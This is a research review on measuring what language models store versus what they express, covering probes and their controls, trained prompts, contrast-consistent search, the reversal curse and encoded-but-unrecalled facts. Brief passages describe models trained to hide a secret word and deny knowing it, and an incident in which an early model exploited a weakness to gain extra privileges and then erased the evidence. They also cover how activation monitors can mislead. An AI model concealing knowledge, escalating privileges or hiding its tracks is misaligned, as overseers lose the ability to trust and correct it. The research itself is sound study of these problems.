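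Even 208 bits can store a telephone number, a password or a simple habit such as writing longer solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style. Some of what fine-tuning brought out may also have been memory of similar problems. Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen may have seen similar examples in its earlier training. If the model was partly relying on memory, its answers would still come from the original weights, but not all of the improvement would be reasoning ability.

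Failure to elicit an ability with such a small update is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters brought the same model to only 83 per cent on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning with an update of that size reached 91. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model uses capacity to learn incidental wording. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about whether the answer was right.

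Tan and colleagues' results with planted codes support this account. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 per cent of that in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning on the same questions stored none by their measure. Even when a two-digit code appeared 64 times in the training set, which gave the model 1,536 attempts at it, at most ten attempts were correct. So if a model can give an obscure fact after reinforcement learning of this kind, that training is a less likely source of the fact than supervised fine-tuning would be.

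The argument from size does not work for ordinary adapters because they are much too large. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million trainable weights and can hold about 80 million bits, which is enough to store more than 250 novels.

### Controls for teaching

When an update is large enough to contain the ability, the most direct control is to give the same fine-tuning to a model known to lack that ability. If this control learns the task just as quickly, the examples are enough to teach it, and the original model's success is no evidence of a latent ability. If the control makes no progress while the original model succeeds after a few examples, the original weights must have contributed something important.

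A control model's failure is informative only if the model is a good enough learner. A smaller model may fail simply because it is small, and Morris and colleagues found that tiny updates improved only larger models. A network with random weights is a worse control because it cannot read the questions. The best control would be a model of the same size and general training that had never seen the relevant material, but training one is expensive. Donoway and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with models that lack a skill and teaching it to some of them before the fine-tuning.

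Even a good control can leave some doubt about what the original model stored. A model that can add will probably learn to multiply faster than one that cannot, even if neither could multiply before. Fast learning therefore shows that the original weights contain something useful for the task, but this may be less than the complete ability.

Researchers also need test items that are independent of the training items. For facts, this means that someone who knew only the training items could not work out the test answers. The fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels met this condition when the test used other authors' books, and Deeb and Roger designed their retraining on supposedly removed facts to meet it too.

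New questions that test an ability are not independent in this sense, because they require the same method as the training questions. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 2,000 three-digit additions, and its accuracy on new additions rose from 77 per cent to about 95 per cent. They estimated that the adapter had stored only about 193 bits specific to the training answers, or roughly a tenth of a bit per answer. They calculated this by comparing the training answers with new ones, then subtracting the difference they found with adapters trained on other additions. Memorised answers do not explain the improvement, but the examples could still have taught the model to add more accurately.

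The rare language presents the same difficulty. If the fine-tuned model translates new sentences well, it has done more than memorise the training sentences, but it may have learned the language's grammar and vocabulary from them. To find out, researchers would have to take a comparable model that had never encountered the language and fine-tune it on the same training sentences.

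## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activations

Researchers can also look for stored content without changing the weights, by reading a model's activations. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. But like a fine-tuned model, a probe may have learned the property from its training examples.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They run several thousand labelled statements through the model and record the activations at one layer, typically at the last token. Each statement then has its own list of numbers h, perhaps 4,000 long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

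p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new statements. Some probes have hidden layers between the activations and the output, which let them learn more complicated rules.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that high accuracy can be weak evidence. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Those activations reveal which word the model is reading, so a probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun even if ELMo had learned nothing about nouns. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned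 these labels, so apart from lucky guesses a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

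All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

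Random labels are not always a good control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label in every sentence, so the best probe for the control only memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, which made it appear the least selective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to encode the labels, as Donoway and colleagues later did for fine-tuning.

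Selectivity is still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one. It is most useful when the control matches a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main results did better than their controls.

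### Trained prompts and a random network

A trained prompt can learn from its examples in the same way. LAMA is a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, such as "Dante was born in ___". Its creators treated the share of blanks a model fills correctly as a lower bound on the facts it stores, since better prompts might bring out more. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), Zhong, Friedman and Chen tested this reasoning on BERT, an early model from Google. For each type of fact, they trained a prompt on 800 examples that were not in the test. Accuracy rose from 31.1 per cent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 per cent with the trained ones.

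BERT may not have supplied all the extra answers. You can't work out John Donne's birthplace from Dante's, but you can learn from 800 facts which answers are common. French accounted for 60 per cent of the native languages, and Antarctica for 72 per cent of the continents. Some names also contain the answer; the Chevrolet Impala, for example, is made by Chevrolet. A simple statistical program that learned such patterns from the training facts got 24.6 per cent of the test right without any language model.

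As a control, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. The random network still produced some correct answers, mostly by giving the most common answer for each type of fact. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, got nothing right with the random network, but with the real BERT it found prompts for six types of fact that produced the most common training answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One prompt made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position someone held. A random-network control can therefore understate how much a prompt learns from its examples, because a trained network is easier to steer towards common answers.

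The researchers then classed a test fact as easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts could predict it, and as hard otherwise. Trained prompts beat handwritten ones by 34.1 percentage points on the easy facts and by 8.7 points on the hard ones. The smaller improvement is better evidence of what BERT stores, though subtler patterns in the training facts may still explain part of it.

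### Answers that rank first but never appear

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to test whether models store more facts than they express. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions each on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to every question. Another model judged which answers were correct. If the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it.

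They measure knowledge by how well a scoring method separates right from wrong answers to the same question:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

External scoring uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The score may be the probability of generating the answer, the same figure adjusted for length, or the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. Internal scoring uses a linear probe on the model's activations. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma apparently confused the two:

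| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. By probability of generation, "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so K is 1. K depends only on the order, so it is 1 even though the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct.

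The probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, 57 per cent higher for Gemma and 14 per cent higher for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was still 7.2 per cent under a stricter count that excluded questions where the model had produced a correct answer in any wording.

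By the earlier formula, an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts probably has less than about a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in any one attempt. A model can evidently be that unlikely to give an answer and still contain information that identifies it as correct. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses only a model's outputs to distinguish facts the model has encoded from facts it can recall.

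### Could the probe have supplied the answers?

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores were computed without such training. Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions to keep the probe from supplying the facts itself. They chose types of fact with many possible answers, because a capital, one of about 200, is far easier to guess than someone's spouse. They removed test questions from the training set and made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question about marriage was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. This kept the probe from learning about a couple from one partner and being tested on the other.

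A probe trained to detect correctness may also fail by detecting only whether the model knows the answer. This can happen if its correct examples come from questions the model can answer and its incorrect ones from questions it cannot. The researchers therefore trained the probe mostly on questions that the model probably could answer. They paired the model's most likely answer, which was correct, with a wrong answer it gave at a high temperature. They also compared only answers to the same question, so detecting that a question is hard would not help the probe.

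This design may have taught the probe to favour likely answers, because the correct examples were those the model was most likely to give. But that bias would lower the score of an answer the model never produced, so it cannot explain the most surprising result.

Common answers are a more serious concern. A few companies make many products, and in the LAMA test the simple statistical program correctly predicted 62 per cent of manufacturers. However, the gap between internal and external scores was statistically significant for all four types of fact in all three models, including spouses. The training questions about spouses reveal almost nothing about the test, so the probe is unlikely to have produced the whole difference.

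The size of the gap is less certain. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the external scores for the same 2,000 questions. Another useful control would be to insert the right answer to a different question, such as another author's name, and check how often the probe ranked it first. If that happened in nearly 9 per cent of cases, the probe might just be ranking real names above ones the model made up.

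### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are unavailable when researchers do not know the truth themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which needs only the questions. The researchers give the model each question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of those, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise:

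loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, averaged over five models. The models' own outputs scored 67.2 per cent after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels scored 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with a series of wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS.

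The method assumes that few things other than truth are consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve as low a loss as a probe for truth. For example, a probe has zero loss if it sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd.

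The proof does not show that a linear probe can detect every such feature, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. In a substantial number of runs, it identified the added word perfectly instead.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described someone called Alice as an expert and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The activations still contained information about the review itself, but it was less prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same difficulty, because a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

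### Models trained to err or keep a secret

Researchers can check what a probe detects by training models to give answers that differ from the knowledge they store. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains Bob. In one set of questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, he counts a city as northern if its longitude is greater than zero.

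They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model gives the correct answer, so a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts the two differ. Probes on the middle layers usually continued to detect the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, or 75 per cent when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. CCS closed 54 per cent in the harder test and only 15 per cent when it was trained on all the examples, so being able to use unlabelled data brought no benefit.

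The result for sums is less impressive than it looks, because a model has to work out the correct sum before it can raise the first digit. But a model can apply Bob's rule about cities without knowing the latitude, and the best method still closed 92 per cent of the gap there, so the models apparently worked out the right answer even when they did not need it.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they know it. Their Taboo models give hints about a word such as "gold" without ever stating it, and the word does not appear in their fine-tuning data. When asked to give hints about any word they liked, these models chose the secret word about as reliably as an ordinary model that had been told it, which confirmed that the Taboo models had learned it.

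One tool that Cywiński and colleagues tested, the logit lens, applies a model's final output step to activations from a middle layer and lists the tokens it would favour. These lists helped another model guess the secrets trained into the first. However, the most effective techniques used only the model's inputs and outputs, so access to activations does not guarantee a stronger test. Fine-tuning on a few hundred similar examples can also leave artificial traces in the activations, which would make these tools look better than they are. The researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to prevent this, but ordinary knowledge may still be harder to read than a secret recently trained into a model.

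### Decodable, used and stored

A property is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the activations. The model uses the property if changing it in the activations would change the output. The property is stored if the weights carry information about it. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Decodable content is evidence of storage only after researchers have ruled out both the prompt and the probe as its source. "Banana" was perfectly decodable, but it came from the prompt. In Gekhman and colleagues' test, the prompt contains the names of a person and the correct spouse, but not the fact that they are married. If the probe did not learn that fact from its training examples either, it must have come from the model's weights.

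A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the content that the probe reads. In Mallen and colleagues' harder test, an ordinary linear classifier and a probe based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements read the truth about equally well, closing 68 and 69 per cent of the gap. But the second probe had a far greater causal effect on the model's output. A classifier can pick up something that only correlates with what the model uses.

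When a probe finds nothing, the content may still be in the weights. Activations depend on the input, and a model answering a question about a Volvo bus need not retrieve Dante's birthplace. If it doesn't, no probe on those activations can find the birthplace, however well the weights store it. Similarly, a model that shows an ability only after a password may do none of the relevant computation without it. Even with the right prompt, a probe may read the wrong layer or token, or the content may have a form that a linear probe cannot detect. For the same reasons, a probe that finds nothing after unlearning does not show that the content was removed from the weights.

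### Translating activations into text

A probe tests only for the property its trainer chose. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team wants to monitor activations directly. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor that reads only the written text may therefore miss more.

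Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the developers train both parts together to make the recovered activation as similar as possible to the original. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbaliser is a complete copy of the model under study and receives the activation where a word would normally go. Before the main training, both parts learn from Claude's summaries of the preceding text.

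Auditors already use these descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports an investigation in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had exploited a weakness to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

But a verbaliser can add far more content of its own than a linear probe can. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the verbaliser shares the prior knowledge of the model it describes, so it is hard to tell whether a statement comes from the verbaliser or the model. The verbaliser may also just reconstruct the text the model is reading, an objection that *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion.

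Descriptions can also be false even when activations are reconstructed accurately from them. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started training from deliberately implausible descriptions, such as one that calls a baking recipe a text about dogs. The resulting system reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained from plausible descriptions, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The system's two parts can apparently share a code in which words do not have their usual meanings. The J++ lens, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, is a simpler tool with less capacity for such a code, because it applies a single linear map at each layer and lists the concepts it finds.

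Secret words are a useful control because a verbaliser trained on the original model has never encountered the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model and has a verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. A verbaliser could still guess the word from hints in the conversation, but Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned it most often at the very start of the model's reply, before it had given any hints.

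Bazzani and Mossing also tested knowledge that nobody had planted. They gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked for the author's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations instead of the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. Qwen's weights must have stored some ability to recognise those clues, which the model could not use when asked directly.

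A description may omit something because the activations do not contain it, because mentioning it does not improve the reconstruction, or because the verbaliser has not yet learned to report it. Bazzani and Mossing saw signs of all three. In the test on historical periods, for example, the descriptions became more useful early in training and then less useful, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

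## Facts a model has encoded but does not produce

To show that a model stores a fact it cannot state when asked, researchers need separate evidence that the fact is in the weights. That evidence is easiest to get when they have written the training data themselves.

### Biographies a model can recite but not use

In another part of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The employer determined a sixth fact, the city where the person worked. In the basic version of the experiment, each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave the facts in a fixed order and the name only at the start. They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked the models the same kinds of question about the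 other half, such as which company Anya Briar Forger worked for.

Before fine-tuning, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy. After fine-tuning, it answered questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly but averaged 9.7 per cent accuracy on the other half. Birth dates, which it got right 33 per cent of the time, accounted for more than half of that average. A model more than five times as large did no better, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

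The weights must nevertheless have stored the facts. Each person's employer was chosen at random from 263 companies, so the model could not have inferred it from general knowledge or from the earlier sentences of a biography. Someone who tested the model only with questions would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about these people, even though fine-tuning is one of the stronger forms of elicitation.

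To find out why it failed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read each fact from the model's activations at six points in a biography, just before each fact appears. The probe for the employer was about 2 per cent accurate, which is close to guessing, until the last token before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to about 100 per cent. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding text rather than to the person's name. This works during training, because the preceding text is always there, but a question supplies only the name. Birth dates were easier because they came directly after the name.

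Accuracy on the second half rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, but only to 41 per cent when the five differed only in wording. When the order also varied, the name was the only thing that always came before the employer, and probes could read all six facts before the biography had stated any of them.

A model's ability to recall a fact also depends on what else it was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, five varied ones for each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

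These models were small and had read little except biographies, whereas the web states most well-known facts in many ways. The result is more relevant to facts that appear in only one document, although the results for celebrities suggest that a model can learn to use those too. Giving the basic model a name in the format of a biography and letting it complete the rest would presumably have been an easier way to get the employers out, because each sentence it wrote would have provided context for the next.

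### Facts that work in one direction

A model may also be able to produce a description from a name but not the name from the description. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each, all with the name first. The largest model produced the exact description from the name 50 per cent of the time but never produced the name from the description.

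Berglund and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the probability of the correct name and that of a random name from the same training set in any of 12 fine-tuned models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Probabilities had revealed the unextractable passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, but they did not reveal this fact, even though a question in the other direction would have shown that the model had learned it.

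Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. Given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers consider this evidence tentative, because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. However, Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

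Models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the problem is not a failure to understand it. The training method matters a great deal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, and zero for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text that kept names and other chosen phrases intact.

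### Encoding and recall in large models

Researchers can't repeat the biography experiment on the largest commercial models because nobody outside the developers knows exactly what those models were trained on. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues described a substitute. They tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts they collected from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data.

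One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and let it continue. They also gave it much the same text followed by a question about the bassist. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two asked for the bassist, and two reversed the question and asked for the band. Each pair had one formal and one conversational wording. The model answered every prompt eight times and passed if more than half of the answers that could be graded were correct.

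encoded = the model passes at least one of the two prompts with the original text

known = the model passes all four questions without the text

The researchers tested encoding only without reasoning, so that the model could not work out the answer step by step. They tested knowledge both with and without reasoning.

| Share of facts | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
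| Encoded | 98.1% | 95.3% | 76.4% | 14.3% |
| Encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Encoded, not known | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |

The strongest models had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning (the paper's results section gives 26 to 34 per cent). Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but they also had a larger share of facts that they had encoded but could not recall.

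The definitions create part of this difference, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose a model passed every prompt with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It would appear to have encoded 99 per cent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66 per cent (0.9⁴), although it did equally well on both kinds of prompt. The definitions also affect comparisons between popular and obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited, and it could recall 84.6 and 63.3 per cent of those encoded facts, respectively. The definitions would produce some of the wider gap in recall even if obscurity affected every prompt equally.

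For the converse inference, the results for particular kinds of question are more useful than the overall gap. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 per cent. It therefore failed at least one of the two direct questions for about 17 per cent of encoded facts, and between 9 and 17 per cent of the individual direct questions. This failure rate is lower than the headline figures suggest, but it still leaves many facts that a model can complete in context but cannot give when asked.

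When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers infer that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one. However, a model given Love and Money as one of four options could recall each band's members and find Paterson among them, which requires only the link from band to member that it already has. The result is therefore good evidence that the model stores the fact, but not that it stores a separate link from Paterson to the band.

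### What reasoning recovers

Models trained to reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. They had no search tools, so the information came from their weights. Reasoning recovered at most 20 per cent of the facts that the models had not encoded.

Reasoning helps even though the questions do not require several steps. Models trained to reason gave the correct answer in a larger share of attempts, which more varied answers would not explain. Gemma models that were only prompted to think step by step gave the correct answer less consistently, so their gains may well come from more variety, which makes it more likely that one of the eight answers is right.

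Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps a model find a fact it already stores, for instance by first writing down related details about a band's early years. They acknowledge that the model might instead infer the answer from other facts. Inference could also work better for encoded facts, because a model that has not encoded one fact about a band may lack the related ones too. In either case, a wrong direct answer did not show that the weights lacked the necessary information.

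### Could the context give the answer away?

The text before a missing name averaged 116 words, and a capable model might guess the name from it without having stored the fact. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues told Gemini-2.5-Pro, which selected the facts, to avoid answers that a reader could guess from the preceding text. For example, a sentence saying that an airline is based in Johannesburg makes "South Africa" too easy to guess. Gemini then checked each candidate with three more prompts. Two tested whether the text allowed only one answer, one with the answer shown and the other without it. The third rejected answers that a reader could reach through common sense, general knowledge or an educated guess, such as "Iran" after a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz. Of the candidates, 35.6 per cent passed all three checks.

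These filters should remove the obvious cases, but they rely on one language model's judgement of what another could guess. The instructions give an example of an acceptable item about a refurbished stadium in Athens that hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics, and they describe the location as a hint. A strong model might well complete that sentence from general knowledge of the Olympics, even if it had not been trained on text about the stadium.

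The smallest Gemma model completed only 14.3 per cent of the facts from the same passages, so the passages evidently do not give the answers away to every model. But a larger model is also better at guessing, so this result does not show how many of GPT-5's successes were guesses. A matched control, like those for memorised text, would be more informative, and the researchers could create one by using the same kinds of prompt for events after a model's training data ends. Without such a control, 95 to 98 per cent is best treated as an upper estimate of what the prompts show the models to have encoded.

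### Available and accessible memories

In 1966, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone distinguished between available memories, which a person has stored, and accessible ones, which the person can retrieve under present conditions. Their participants learned lists of words that belonged to categories, and recalled more of them when given the category names. Without those cues, some words had been available but not accessible. A fact that a model has encoded but cannot recall is available but not accessible in the same sense.

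A speaker in a tip-of-the-tongue state cannot produce a word but may be able to give its meaning or first letter. Hearing the first sound often brings the word back. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test for language models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They call the human case a "motivating analogy" and do not claim that people and models share a mechanism. Calderon and colleagues draw the same comparison with a similar reservation.

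People in a tip-of-the-tongue state usually notice that they are missing a word, whereas the models in this test typically gave a wrong answer. A token can be a whole word, so it may reveal more than a first sound does. But the distinction between available and accessible only separates what a system stores from what a particular cue can retrieve, so it does not depend on any theory of the brain.

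### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on three collections of English questions. They first let a model answer normally. Then they placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of its reply and let it continue. They based the main results on answers of at least two tokens, because the cue would give away the whole of a one-token answer.

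The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46.3 per cent of 4,628 wrong answers and made 5.5 per cent of the right ones wrong. Many answers appear to go wrong at the first token. In the same model, uncertainty was highest at that point, and the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined.

Starting the reply with a random token reduced accuracy by an average of 22.7 percentage points across all models. In tests on two Llama models, starting it with the most likely token that did not begin the correct answer reduced accuracy by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference.

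These controls show that the content of the cue matters, but a correct hint would also help a model that was only guessing. In an example from Sok and colleagues, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Suppose a model knows only that the answer is one of 200 equally likely cities, and five of them start with the token it receives. The cue raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 20 per cent by supplying about 5.3 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the city. Sok and colleagues therefore do not treat a corrected error as proof that the model had encoded the answer. They call such errors "cue-recoverable" and test separately whether the models had the knowledge.

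In one of these tests, they compared the cue with reasoning by letting Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times without a cue. At least one attempt was right for 77 per cent of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59 per cent of all the model's errors. The overlap is suggestive, but easily guessed answers would also produce it, since both a hint and 16 attempts help a guesser. Sok and colleagues attribute this criterion for encoding to Calderon and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without reasoning.

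### The crossed-cue control

A better test compares the correct first token with an equally plausible wrong one. Suppose the answer to one question is Paris and the answer to another is London. The researchers give the model each question twice, once starting the answer with "P" and once with "L". If the model has encoded only that each answer is a city, it should continue with equal confidence after either letter. If it has encoded both answers, it should be more confident after "P" on the first question and after "L" on the second.

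Sok and colleagues paired questions from the same collection that had the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date. They used only questions for which the correct start was not among the model's leading candidates. For the main comparison, they also required the model's probabilities for the two starts to be within a factor of about 2.7 of each other before it received a cue. They then measured confidence by the model's average uncertainty about each token as it continued.

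After some tokens, a model may continue confidently whatever the question is, as when it follows "Leon" with "ardo". Using each token once as the right cue and once as the wrong one removes this source of error, because the extra confidence then counts against the correct answer as often as for it.

The wrong cue changed the model's answer about as often as the correct one did. For Llama 3.1 8B, the wrong cue changed the answer in 78 per cent of questions and the correct cue in 74 per cent. We therefore can't infer anything about what the model has encoded from a change of answer. However, four models were more confident after the correct cue than after the wrong one in 60.0 to 66.7 per cent of questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

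This is convincing evidence that the models had some information about answers they had failed to start, but it does not show which answers. If a model recognised the correct start for some questions and was at chance on the rest, scores of 60.0 and 66.7 per cent would mean that it recognised the start for 20 and 33 per cent of the questions. Those figures are well below the share of errors that the cue corrects, although these questions are difficult by design.

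Partial knowledge could also produce the difference. A model that has encoded that the 1900 Olympics took place in France, but not in which city, would probably continue more confidently after "P" than after "L". Comparing answers of the same narrower type, such as cities with cities, reduced the preference only slightly in Llama 3.1 8B, but it would not rule out partial knowledge. A model with partial knowledge would still store information about the answer, but less than the complete fact.

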